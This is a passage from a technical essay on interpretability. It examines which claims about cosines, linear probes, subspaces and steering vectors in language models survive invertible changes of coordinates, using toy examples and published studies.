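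A dictionary can still lead to claims about the model alone. A researcher can take a feature vector that an autoencoder has learned, add it to an activation, and measure how the next-token probabilities change. The result holds in every equivalent model, as long as the vector's coordinates change along with those of the activations. It doesn't depend on how the researcher got the vector, or on whether another autoencoder would have learned it too.

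## What do cosines and right angles between concepts show?

Dictionaries, probes and difference vectors all produce directions, which are usually compared by their cosine. Researchers tend to take a cosine near 1 as a sign that a model treats two concepts as similar, and a cosine near 0 as a sign that it treats them as unrelated.

In the toy model, the shear reduces the angle between the gender arrow (1, 0) and the language arrow (0, 1) from 90 to 45 degrees, which raises their cosine from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher would call the concepts unrelated before the shear and closely related after it, although the shear doesn't change the model's predictions.

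For any change of coordinates A, the new cosine between two token arrows u and v is

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), where G = AᵀA.

Applying A and then measuring with the Euclidean metric is therefore the same as keeping the old coordinates and measuring with the metric G. If A is a rotation, G is the identity and no cosine changes. For the shear, G = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], so the cosine between the token arrows is 1/√(1 · 2) ≈ 0.71. Context vectors transform by A⁻ᵀ, so their cosines use G⁻¹ instead of G. In the toy model, the shear changes the cosine between the two axes of the context space from 0 to −0.71, so the angle between them widens while the angle between the token arrows narrows.

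An invertible matrix can map any set of linearly independent vectors to any other independent set of the same size, so it can change the cosine between two independent concept directions to any number strictly between −1 and 1. For example, it can change a cosine of 0.99 to 0. A single matrix can also change all the cosines among 27 independent concept directions to match those among any other 27 independent directions. Only cosines of exactly 1 or −1 always stay the same, because one vector is then a multiple of the other, and invertible matrices preserve linear relations.

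### Two penalties in a recommender system

The recent debate about cosines began with recommender systems, which predict the items a user will like. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that learn a vector for each user and each item and use their dot product as the prediction. Users therefore correspond to contexts in a language model, and items to tokens.

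The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XEFᵀ, where E and F are learned matrices. The rows of XE are the user vectors and the rows of F are the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives, in which |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and μ sets the strength of a penalty on large values:

1. |X − XEFᵀ|² + μ|EFᵀ|²
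2. |X − XEFᵀ|² + μ(|XE|² + |F|²)

The first objective depends on E and F only through their product, so doubling a coordinate of every user vector and halving the same coordinate of every item vector doesn't change the predictions or the penalty. Steck and colleagues consider only such rescalings of separate coordinates, but applying any invertible matrix to the user vectors and its inverse transpose to the item vectors would also leave both unchanged. The cosines between items therefore depend on an arbitrary choice. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Other choices give the same predictions but quite different similarities.

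The second objective penalises the user and item sides separately, which removes this freedom. Suppose the squares of one coordinate sum to 16 over the users and to 1 over the items, for a total of 17. Halving the coordinate for users and doubling it for items doesn't change the predictions but lowers the total to 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest that any rescaling of that coordinate can reach. Training to the optimum therefore balances the two sides and leaves only rotations free. Rotations don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique.

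Unique cosines needn't be good measures of similarity. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second penalty's scaling is the best one for comparing meanings, and they cite evidence that the first penalty gives better predictions on new data. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belonged to five known clusters. From the same data, three reasonable scalings under the first penalty and the unique solution under the second produced very different patterns of item cosines.

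The uniqueness result doesn't apply to weight decay, which most language models use. Weight decay resembles the second penalty, but it acts on the weights of every layer and doesn't directly penalise the context vectors. Steck and colleagues expect cosines in deep networks to be at least as unreliable, because different layers may be regularised differently.

One remedy is to compare the model's predictions instead of its learned vectors. Two users are then similar if the model predicts similar scores for them across all items. The result is the same for every choice of scaling, but the weight of each item still has to be chosen.

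### Changing the cosines of a trained network

Cain measured how much cosines can change in trained networks. The average change was 0.13 in the digit-recognition network and only 0.05 in a network that classifies the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. However, the lists of nearest neighbours changed just as much for the photographs as for the digits, with an overlap of 0.72.

An overlap score of 0.72 means that about 16% of the neighbours were replaced, not roughly 28% as Cain takes it to mean. The score divides the number of images in both lists by the number in at least one of them, so two lists of ten that share 8.4 images score 8.4/11.6, or 0.72.

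The effect grows as the stretch becomes more uneven. Cain tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. At a ratio of 1, the matrix is a rotation, so the cosines stay the same. At a ratio of 20, the cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and about 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour.

However, Cain inserted these matrices by hand, at a single layer of small networks. The experiments show how much the cosines could change without affecting the predictions, but not how much they differ between networks that people train in practice. That difference may be smaller, since the two Pythia-160M runs that Nelson and colleagues compared seemed to differ mostly by a rotation.

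### Does training on unit-length vectors help?

Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. Bouhsine argues that requiring every item vector to have length 1 throughout training rules out stretching some coordinates and shrinking others, because some vectors would then no longer have length 1. Bouhsine agrees that rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help. A cosine already divides by the lengths, so the arbitrary stretch remains in the angles.

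The proof has a gap. Suppose a rescaling multiplies coordinate i of every item vector b by sᵢ. An item of length 1 keeps its length if

(s₁² − 1)b₁² + … + (s_d² − 1)b_d² = 0.

Bouhsine's conclusion that every term must be zero does not follow, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Four items at (±1, ±1)/√2 give a counterexample. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps every item at length 1, since (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. But the cosine between the items that started at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 rises from 0 to 0.5. The user vectors have no length constraint, so they can absorb the inverse rescaling and leave the predictions unchanged.

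The conclusion holds if the items are varied enough. A fifth item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, which would change the item's length from 1 to √1.5. But Bouhsine considers only matrices that rescale each coordinate separately, and other matrices are harder to rule out. For example, if the items are (1, 0) and (0, 1), any such rescaling other than the identity changes at least one length, but the matrix [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]] preserves both lengths and raises the cosine between the items from 0 to 0.6.

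To rule out every transformation except rotations and reflections, the items must provide d(d + 1)/2 independent conditions, the same number that the contexts must provide for a final RMSNorm to fix the angles. For vectors of width 768, that is about 295,000 items. A service with a few thousand products has too few, but a model that accepts any text might have enough possible inputs.

The defence works best when the training objective uses the cosine itself. Sentence-transformers, which turn whole texts into vectors, are one example. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that they are made by fine-tuning a language model so that the cosine between two texts' vectors reflects how similar the texts are in meaning. That cosine is the model's output, so two models with the same outputs must give the same cosines.

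CLIP, which matches images with captions, is an intermediate case because its training loss uses the cosine between an image and a caption but not between two images. Next-token training constrains cosines even less directly, because its loss contains no cosine between two tokens or two contexts.

### Cosines between attention keys

The architecture of an attention head allows the cosines between keys to change. Even with rotary position encoding, each pair of coordinates can be scaled separately.

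For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first two coordinates of every key and halving those of every query changes no attention score, but these two keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0.6.

When a model processes a long text, it stores the keys of earlier tokens, which takes up memory. KeyDiff uses the cosines between stored keys to decide which tokens to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that two versions of a model that compute the same function could then discard different tokens. They object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, since that geometry can change while the computation stays the same, but they don't dispute that the method works well.

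They also propose a distance that avoids the problem. For two keys k₁ and k₂, it is defined by

distance² = average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the model's queries q.

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It is computed only from attention scores, so it is the same in every equivalent copy. If the queries vary equally in all directions, it is proportional to the Euclidean distance, and for keys of equal length it then ranks pairs in the same order as the cosine. The average also depends on which texts supply the queries, but a user can choose texts that resemble those the model will process.

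### How small is a small cosine?

Another problem with near-right angles is that almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the standard derivation. If the first axis is chosen to lie along one of the directions, the cosine between that direction and a random unit vector is the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d.

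LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model, has a width of 4,096. Two random directions of this width typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, which puts them within a degree of a right angle. Among the 351 pairs that 27 random directions form, the largest cosine would typically be only about 0.05. One would therefore expect nearly all the cosines in a table of 27 concepts to be close to zero even if the model had not organised the concepts at all.

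Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to earlier work on the geometry of concepts in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found similar near-right angles between opposites such as joy and sadness, between nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and in a model with untrained token vectors. They measured these angles after whitening, which itself tends to make vectors closer to perpendicular.

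A baseline of random directions can also be too low, because real vectors aren't spread evenly. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosines between all pairs of input token vectors in each of several models. The average was 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT, but only 0.02 for one version of its successor RoBERTa. All three models have a width of 768, which gives a random baseline of 0.036. So two GPT-2 tokens with a cosine of 0.27 are no more similar than average, and a cosine of 0 would be five standard deviations below the average.

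Cosines between token vectors can partly reflect an offset that the vectors share. In the toy model, "queen" at (1, 0) and "roi" at (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to every token vector leaves the predictions unchanged but moves these words to (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. Differences between token vectors avoid this problem because the offset cancels.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* describes earlier work by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine and hide the information in the other coordinates. Suppose vectors have 4,096 coordinates that are independent and normally distributed around zero. If one coordinate has half the total variance and the others share the rest equally, the typical size of the cosine between two vectors is about 0.34, compared with 0.016 if all coordinates have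 equal variance.

A better baseline comes from the model's own vectors. A researcher can compare the cosine between two concept directions built from word pairs with the cosines between directions built the same way from random word pairs. Park and colleagues used 100,000 random pairs for a related purpose, to check that the word pairs for a concept point in a common direction. A random-pair baseline shows whether a cosine is unusual for one set of weights and one metric. But a change of coordinates alters both the cosine and the baseline, possibly by different amounts.

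### What can replace a right angle?

Researchers often use a right angle to mean that a model can change one concept and leave another alone. Park and colleagues show how to express this without a metric, by pairing a step in the context space with a vector in the token space.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian aren't separable, because one word can't undergo both.

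For a concept W, let γ_W be the direction of the arrows between tokens that differ only in W, such as "king" and "queen". Let λ_W be the direction of a step between contexts that makes W more likely and doesn't affect the odds for any separable concept. For example, such a step might lead from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that if Z is separable from W, then

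λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

This follows from the softmax formula. Suppose Z is language and γ_Z is the vector from "king" to "roi". The log-odds of "roi" against "king" in a context λ are then λ·γ_Z. Adding cλ_W to λ changes them to λ·γ_Z + c(λ_W·γ_Z), so they stay the same for every c exactly when λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

| Quantity in the toy model | Original | Sheared |
|---|---|---|
| Gender arrow between tokens, γ_W | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
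| Language arrow between tokens, γ_Z | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between the two arrows | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gender step between contexts, λ_W | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Pairing of the gender step with the gender arrow | 1 | 1 |
| Pairing of the gender step with the language arrow | 0 | 0 |

In the sheared model, adding the gender step to the context (2, −1) gives (3, −2). This raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 2 to 3 and keeps the log-odds of "roi" against "king" at 1. The step changes gender but not language, even though the two token arrows are 45 degrees apart.

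Measured pairings are rarely exactly zero, but their size is meaningful because each is a change in log-odds. A researcher can divide the side effect, λ_W·γ_Z, by the intended effect, λ_W·γ_W. If the token arrows are those for "queen" and "roi" against "king", a ratio of 0.1 means that the step changes the log-odds for language by a tenth as much as those for gender. The ratio is the same in every equivalent model and, unlike an angle, can reveal one-sided effects. For example, a step meant to change gender might have no effect on language, while a step meant to change language also affects gender.

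### Reading features without interference

The same distinction applies to features in a middle layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer that represents each feature j by adding a vector aⱼ, multiplied by the feature's value zⱼ. A probe bᵢ that should read feature i then gives

bᵢ·(z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ) = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ).

The probe bᵢ reads feature i perfectly if bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j. These conditions don't include the angle between aᵢ and aⱼ. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the vectors for "cat" and "happy" aren't perpendicular, but probes can still read both features without error. They also prove that a layer can store many features whose vectors are highly correlated with one another, and that the features' probes can be highly correlated too.

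If a layer with d dimensions has more than d features, the unwanted pairings can't all be zero, because the table of pairings has rank at most d. But they can all be small. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to keep the total interference below a fixed limit.

Right angles may still be useful for limiting noise when reading features. If two feature vectors of length 1 meet at an angle θ, the shortest probe that reads one without responding to the other has length 1/sin θ, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees. Longer probes amplify noise more. Garg and colleagues similarly prove that limits on the vectors' lengths restrict how far the geometry can depart from near-right angles. But lengths also depend on the metric, so the noise argument favours right angles in the stored coordinates only if the noise there is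 about equally strong in every direction.

Right angles also don't guarantee statistical independence, as *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves using a sphere. When context vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, readings along two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, but if one is as large as possible, the other must be 0.

A zero pairing at one layer also doesn't rule out interactions later in the network, where the processing is nonlinear. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal.

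### Why do raw cosines sometimes work?

Euclidean cosines often look sensible, which is surprising if training doesn't determine the metric. Park and colleagues compared 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular under the Euclidean metric. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words had high cosines with many concepts it should be separable from. The direction from English to French also had low cosines with those from French to German and from French to Spanish, although all three involve French. In a second model, Gemma-2B, the Euclidean cosines did not reflect the meanings of the concepts.

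Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the successes. They analyse a simplified model of text in which yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. They prove that if no chain of dependencies connects two concepts and the model has learned the right probabilities, the context step for one concept pairs to zero with the token arrow for the other. This result needs no metric because it pairs a vector from one space with a vector from the other.

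The zero pairing becomes a right angle between two token arrows if each concept's context step is also parallel to its own token arrow. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to make them parallel. When a context rules out one value of a concept, the model has to give that value a probability near zero, which requires a large dot product between the step and the arrow. They prove for a simplified version of this task that if the step and the arrow start out perpendicular and equally long, gradient descent turns them towards each other.

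In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between steps and arrows for the same concept was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2, steps and arrows were better aligned for the same concept than for different concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that steps and arrows can fail to align in real models.

The match between the gender step and the gender arrow comes from training. The predictions don't guarantee it, because the toy shear moves the two 45 degrees apart without changing the predictions. Claims about the match therefore need evidence from several training runs.

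In the same simulations, models with enough dimensions learned nearly perpendicular directions even for concepts that depended on each other, which is a reason not to infer from a right angle that two concepts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the vectors become long while the pairings between different concepts stay moderate. For example, if a context step and a token arrow both have length 10 and their pairing is 2, their cosine is only 0.02, but adding the step still multiplies the odds for the other concept by e², or about 7.4.

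## Which probe and subspace claims hold for every equivalent model?

A linear probe computes w·λ(x) + b, where w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. Suppose an equivalent model has the context vectors λ′(x) = Bλ(x), for some invertible matrix B. Like any reading vector, w then becomes w′ = B⁻ᵀw, and the constant stays the same, because

w′·λ′(x) = (wᵀB⁻¹)(Bλ(x)) = w·λ(x).

Every probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives the same output for every text. If a threshold on the first probe separates French texts from English ones, the same threshold works for the second. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach is also the same in both models.

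In the toy model, the weights (0, 1) compute the log-odds for French and give 1 for the context (2, 1). In the sheared model, the matching context is (2, −1) and the weights become (1, 1), which also give 2 − 1 = 1. The old weights would give −1 for (2, −1).

### Subspaces

Some concepts need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues give the example of days and months, which language models can represent as circles in a plane. An invertible matrix B sends a subspace U to BU, the set of all vectors Bu with u in U, and four facts follow:

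- BU has the same dimension as U. If some combination of Bu₁, …, Buₖ is zero, multiplying by B⁻¹ shows that the same combination of u₁, …, uₖ is zero, so independent vectors stay independent.
- If U lies inside V, then BU lies inside BV, and multiplying by B⁻¹ gives the converse.
- The intersection of BU and BV is the image of the intersection of U and V. A vector in both images equals Bu and Bv for some u and v, and Bu = Bv only if u = v.
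- Parallel differences stay parallel with the same ratio, because u = cv implies Bu = cBv.

To show these facts on the toy model, we add a third coordinate for number, with "kings" at (0, 0, 1) and "queens" at (1, 0, 1). We then change every token vector (a, b, c) to (a, b + c, c) and every context vector (a, b, c) to (a, b, c − b). This preserves all the logits.

| Property of the token arrows | Original | After the change |
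|---|---|---|
| Gender, language and number arrows | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) |
| Dimension of the gender–language and gender–number planes | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Do both planes contain the gender arrow? | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection of the planes | The gender line | The gender line |
| Is "king" to "queen" parallel to "kings" to "queens"? | Yes | Yes |
| Angle between the planes | 90° | 45° |

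The last row is an example of a principal angle. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between two such vectors that are perpendicular to all those already chosen. These angles need a metric, as the table shows.

In practice it is hard to compare subspaces or measure rank without a metric. Two ten-dimensional subspaces fitted to noisy data in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost never share a nonzero vector, even if the model uses the same directions for both concepts. Researchers want to know whether the subspaces nearly intersect, which depends on the metric. Exact rank is invariant, but noise usually gives measured activations full rank, so researchers count only the directions whose variance exceeds some threshold. That count can change when the coordinates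 are stretched.

### Labels from the model's own answers

A researcher usually supplies the labels for a probe. Marconato and colleagues instead define linear probing by what the model itself would answer. Take a text s, a query q such as "Is the text written in English?", and a set of possible replies. The model can be linearly probed for q if some matrix W and vector b satisfy, for every text s,

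softmax(Wλ(s) + b) = the model's probabilities for the replies after sq.

Here sq is the text s followed by the query q, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over the chosen replies. The probe's only input is the vector for s, computed before the model processes the query.

Such a probe exists if the query acts on the context vectors in a linear way. Let Γ be a subspace that contains the differences between the replies' token vectors. Marconato and colleagues say that the model linearly represents q on Γ if there are a matrix R and a vector r, the same for all texts, such that

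δ·λ(sq) = δ·(Rλ(s) + r) for every δ in Γ.

(They write this condition with an orthogonal projection onto Γ, but the pairings show that it needs no metric.) If δ is the difference between the token vectors for "yes" and "no", the left side is the log-odds of "yes" after the query. The right side equals (Rᵀδ)·λ(s) + δ·r, which is a linear probe on the text alone with weights Rᵀδ.

Their definition of a linear subspace also links a text to the same text followed by a question. For instance, the log-odds of "Roma" against "Rome" after a text might match a linear function of the vector that the model computes after the text and a question asking whether it is in English or Italian. If so, the subspace that contains the vector from "Rome" to "Roma" carries the information needed to answer the question.

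Suppose that, in the toy model, the log-odds of "yes" after "Is the text in French?" are 3b − 1, where b is the second coordinate of λ(s). The weights (0, 3) and the constant −1 reproduce these log-odds, giving 2 for the context (2, 1). In the sheared model, the weights (3, 3) and the same constant also reproduce them, giving 3·2 − 3·1 − 1 = 2 for that context.

### All or none

Marconato and colleagues' Theorem 14 shows that, under certain conditions, either all equivalent models linearly represent a query or none do. When the diversity condition holds, the proof takes one substitution. Put λ′ = Bλ, δ′ = B⁻ᵀδ, R′ = BRB⁻¹ and r′ = Br. Then

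δ′·λ′(sq) = δ·λ(sq) = δ·(Rλ(s) + r) = δ′·(R′λ′(s) + r′).

The second model represents the query with R′ and r′. The same holds for their definitions of probing and linear subspaces, which follow from this one.

Without diversity, the theorem needs two more conditions. The token differences in Γ must lie in the part of the token space that affects predictions, and the probe weights Rᵀδ must read only the part of the context vectors that affects predictions. As an example of what the second condition rules out, suppose the toy model's context vectors have an extra coordinate that doesn't change their inner products with any token vector. This coordinate is 1 for each text s after which the model would answer "yes" to some query q and −1 for each text after which it would answer "no", and the other coordinates carry no information about the answer. An equivalent model could store the square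 of this coordinate, which is 1 for every text. It would still answer the query correctly, because it computes the vector for sq anew from all the tokens, but no probe on λ′(s) could predict the answer.

The theorem also assumes that the linear relation is exact for every possible text and that the two models' predictions are identical. Much can change when the predictions only nearly agree. Nielsen and colleagues' distilled image classifiers matched their teacher's class labels but lost almost all of its linearly readable attributes.

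By Theorem 15, if two differences between token vectors are parallel in one model, they are parallel in every equivalent model, but only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Being parallel within that part means that the log-odds for one pair of tokens are a fixed multiple of the log-odds for the other pair in every context. The tokens need not mean anything, so the differences for two pairs of random strings could also be parallel.

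Suppose the toy model's token vectors have a third coordinate, which is 0 in every context vector. If "queen" moves to (1, 0, 5) and "reine" to (1, 1, −3), while "king" and "roi" keep a third coordinate of 0, no prediction changes. But the arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" are now (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −3), about 150 degrees apart.

### Why is there more parallelism than the theorem requires?

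Such distortions do not seem to happen in practice. Marconato and colleagues point to many plots, dating back to word vectors in 2013, in which related arrows still look parallel after PCA reduces the vectors to a few dimensions. If the components that don't affect predictions were large and irregular, as the theorem allows, they would account for most of the variance, so they would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. They must therefore be small in the models people have studied.

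Marconato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Models may satisfy the diversity condition. In that case there are no such components, and all equivalent models of the same width share parallelism in the whole space. Alternatively, the architecture or training algorithm may favour models with small distortions.

The first reason is plausible, since Nielsen and colleagues consider diversity easy to satisfy with a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's. The second probably contributes too. For each training text x, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token vector is a multiple of the context vector λ(x), so plain gradient descent never changes a component of a token vector that is perpendicular to every context vector. That component stays at its small starting value, or shrinks under weight decay. This argument doesn't cover models that reuse their token vectors as inputs, or models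 trained with Adam, which scales each coordinate separately.

Neither reason explains why related words have parallel arrows. Marconato and colleagues leave that to future work, because a proof that equivalent models either all have a property or all lack it doesn't show that they have it.

### The fitted weights can depend on the metric

The invariance proof shows that a matching probe exists in the second model, but a researcher who fits a probe to each model may not find the matching pair.

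Most researchers add an L2 penalty, μ|w|², to keep the weights small. Suppose the training set for the toy model has two texts, (2, 1) with label 1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Many weight vectors fit both labels, but with the penalty, the trained weights are a multiple of (2, 1) for any positive μ. In the sheared model, the same texts are at (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so the trained weights are a multiple of (2, −1). The shear moves a new text at (1, 4) to (1, 3). The first probe's output for this text has the sign of 2·1 + 1·4 = 6, and the second's has the sign of 2·1 − 1·3 = −1. The probes therefore give the text opposite labels, although the models make identical predictions and the probes had the same training labels.

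Yao and colleagues note that a probe trained with an L2 penalty is consistent only under isometries. That consistency is enough for a residual stream with RMSNorm, but not for attention keys. A researcher could avoid the problem by instead penalising the variance of the probe's outputs over a fixed set of texts, wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. This variance is the same in every equivalent model, though it depends on which texts are used.

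Early stopping has a similar effect. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training vectors λ to the probe's weights. After a change of coordinates B, the steps add multiples of Bλ, but they would need to add multiples of B⁻ᵀλ to keep the probe's predictions the same. With enough varied texts, both runs eventually reach the unique least-squares solution in their own coordinates, and these two solutions make the same predictions. Probes stopped earlier generally don't.

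Reducing the vectors to their leading principal components before fitting can determine whether a working probe exists at all. If a concept lies along an axis with little variance, PCA discards it, but stretching that axis enough beforehand would keep it. Yao and colleagues find the same flaw in SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. Its second stage gives the same result under any invertible linear map, but it can't recover the low-variance directions that the first stage discards.

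### Moving a probe to another model

Separately trained models, though not equivalent, also show that a property can be readable in two models even when probe weights fitted in one model's coordinates don't work in the other's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Probes for trivia questions scored 96.6 on the model they were trained on, where 50 is chance, but 48.0 when copied directly to the other model. When the probes instead used coordinates defined by 300 shared anchors, they scored 94.0 across models.

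Another solution is to fit the matrix B. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a linear map from the activation space of Pythia-160M to that of Pythia-70M, then applies a probe trained on the smaller model to the mapped activations. This is equivalent to applying the transposed map to the probe and using it on the original activations.

Copying a probe works better between a model and its own descendants. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that safety probes from four base models still worked, unchanged, on distilled successors. The "rotation" in the title is the angle between the two models' safety directions, measured after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. The angle therefore depends on the choice of metric, although the alternatives tested in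 the paper gave similar results. The copied probe's success depends only on its outputs.

### When almost any labelling is readable

A probe can fit any labels on texts whose vectors are linearly independent, so its success on them is invariant but uninformative. The problem fades gradually as the number of texts grows past the width. In the toy model, four contexts at the corners of a square can be given two labels in 16 ways, and a line separates the labels in 14 of them. In 1965, Thomas Cover proved that for points in general position, at least half of all labellings are separable if there are at most twice as many points as adjustable weights. For a width of 4,096, that limit is about 8,200 texts.

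Testing the probe on new texts removes much of this problem, but not all. A probe for parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun, and "dog" can appear again in the test set. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore introduced control tasks, which assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that if the difference is small, one can't tell whether the probe reads the property or exploits something else.

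Recent tests show why probes need to be compared with controls. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for object colour in a Llama base model ranked the correct answer in its top ten 82% of the time, but the control probe did so 88% of the time. Control probes did at least as well as the real ones in all six models. By contrast, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports almost perfect probes for an artificial task, sequence parity, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%.

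A control task has to account for the shortcut that a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where a perfect probe scores 1 and chance is 0.5.

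### Readable but unused

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it for the behaviour in question. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, then ranked the features once by the pairing of the probe's weights with each feature's direction and once by how strongly each feature's activity affects the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

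They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap was narrower, at 12% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

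This is weaker evidence of unused information than it appears, because ranking features by probe weight ignores how active they are and can include features that contribute little to the probe's output on these texts. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to that output, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the 16 features from both lists did. Much of what this probe reads therefore affects the answers, but its weights alone don't show which features matter.

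A model's use of a concept can also change while the concept stays highly readable. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models. They measured the share of the loss gradient's squared length in the subspace defined by a probe's weights, and compared it with the shares for a random subspace and a control probe. For concepts such as part of speech, this share peaked early, mostly within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then declined without falling to the control's level. For several concepts, the probes' performance rose and levelled off while the share fell. The gradient and the probe weights are both reading vectors, so the comparison doesn't mix two kinds of object, but measuring squared length still requires a metric.

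Models use some other properties that probes can read. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows that adding a language direction to the hidden states of several models reliably changes the language they write in. Removing the direction doesn't fully erase the language, so the models must also represent it elsewhere.

A failed probe is also not enough to show that a model doesn't use the information. In the object-colour experiment, no probe beat its control, but adding a task vector to the activations made most of the six models perform the task, with success rates between 48% and 90%.

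## Does steering or erasing a concept need a metric?

Adding a task vector is one of several ways to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Researchers mainly use three kinds of edit:

- *Steering* adds a displacement v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.
- *Directional ablation* removes the component of h along a chosen direction.
- *Concept erasure* changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a concept from them.

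Suppose an equivalent model has the activation Bh wherever the original has h. A recipe for an edit carries over if it gives an edit E in the original and E′ in the equivalent model such that E′(Bh) = B·E(h). The two edited models then still make the same predictions as each other.

### Adding a vector

For steering, B(h + αv) = Bh + α(Bv), so a method that gives v in the original model must give Bv in the second model to have the same effect. A difference of means does this. Probe weights w instead become B⁻ᵀw, which keeps the probe's output wᵀh unchanged. Adding the second model's probe weights to its activations has the same effect as adding (BᵀB)⁻¹w in the original, which generally differs from w unless B is a rotation or reflection.

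In the toy model, suppose the average context vector of French texts minus that of English texts is (0, 1). The probe for the log-odds of French also has weights (0, 1). Adding either vector to the context (2, 1) gives (2, 2), which raises the log-odds of French from 1 to 2 and leaves the log-odds of female at 2.

In the sheared model, the context is (2, −1), the difference of means is still (0, 1), and the probe weights are (1, 1). Adding the difference of means gives (2, 0), and both log-odds are again 2. Adding the probe weights gives (3, 0), and both log-odds are 3, so this edit now changes gender as well, and changes French twice as much as before.

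### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared the two kinds of vector on LLaMA-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method has three steps:

1. For each attention head, train a probe on the head's output to tell true answers from false ones.
2. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of 1,024 in the main setting.
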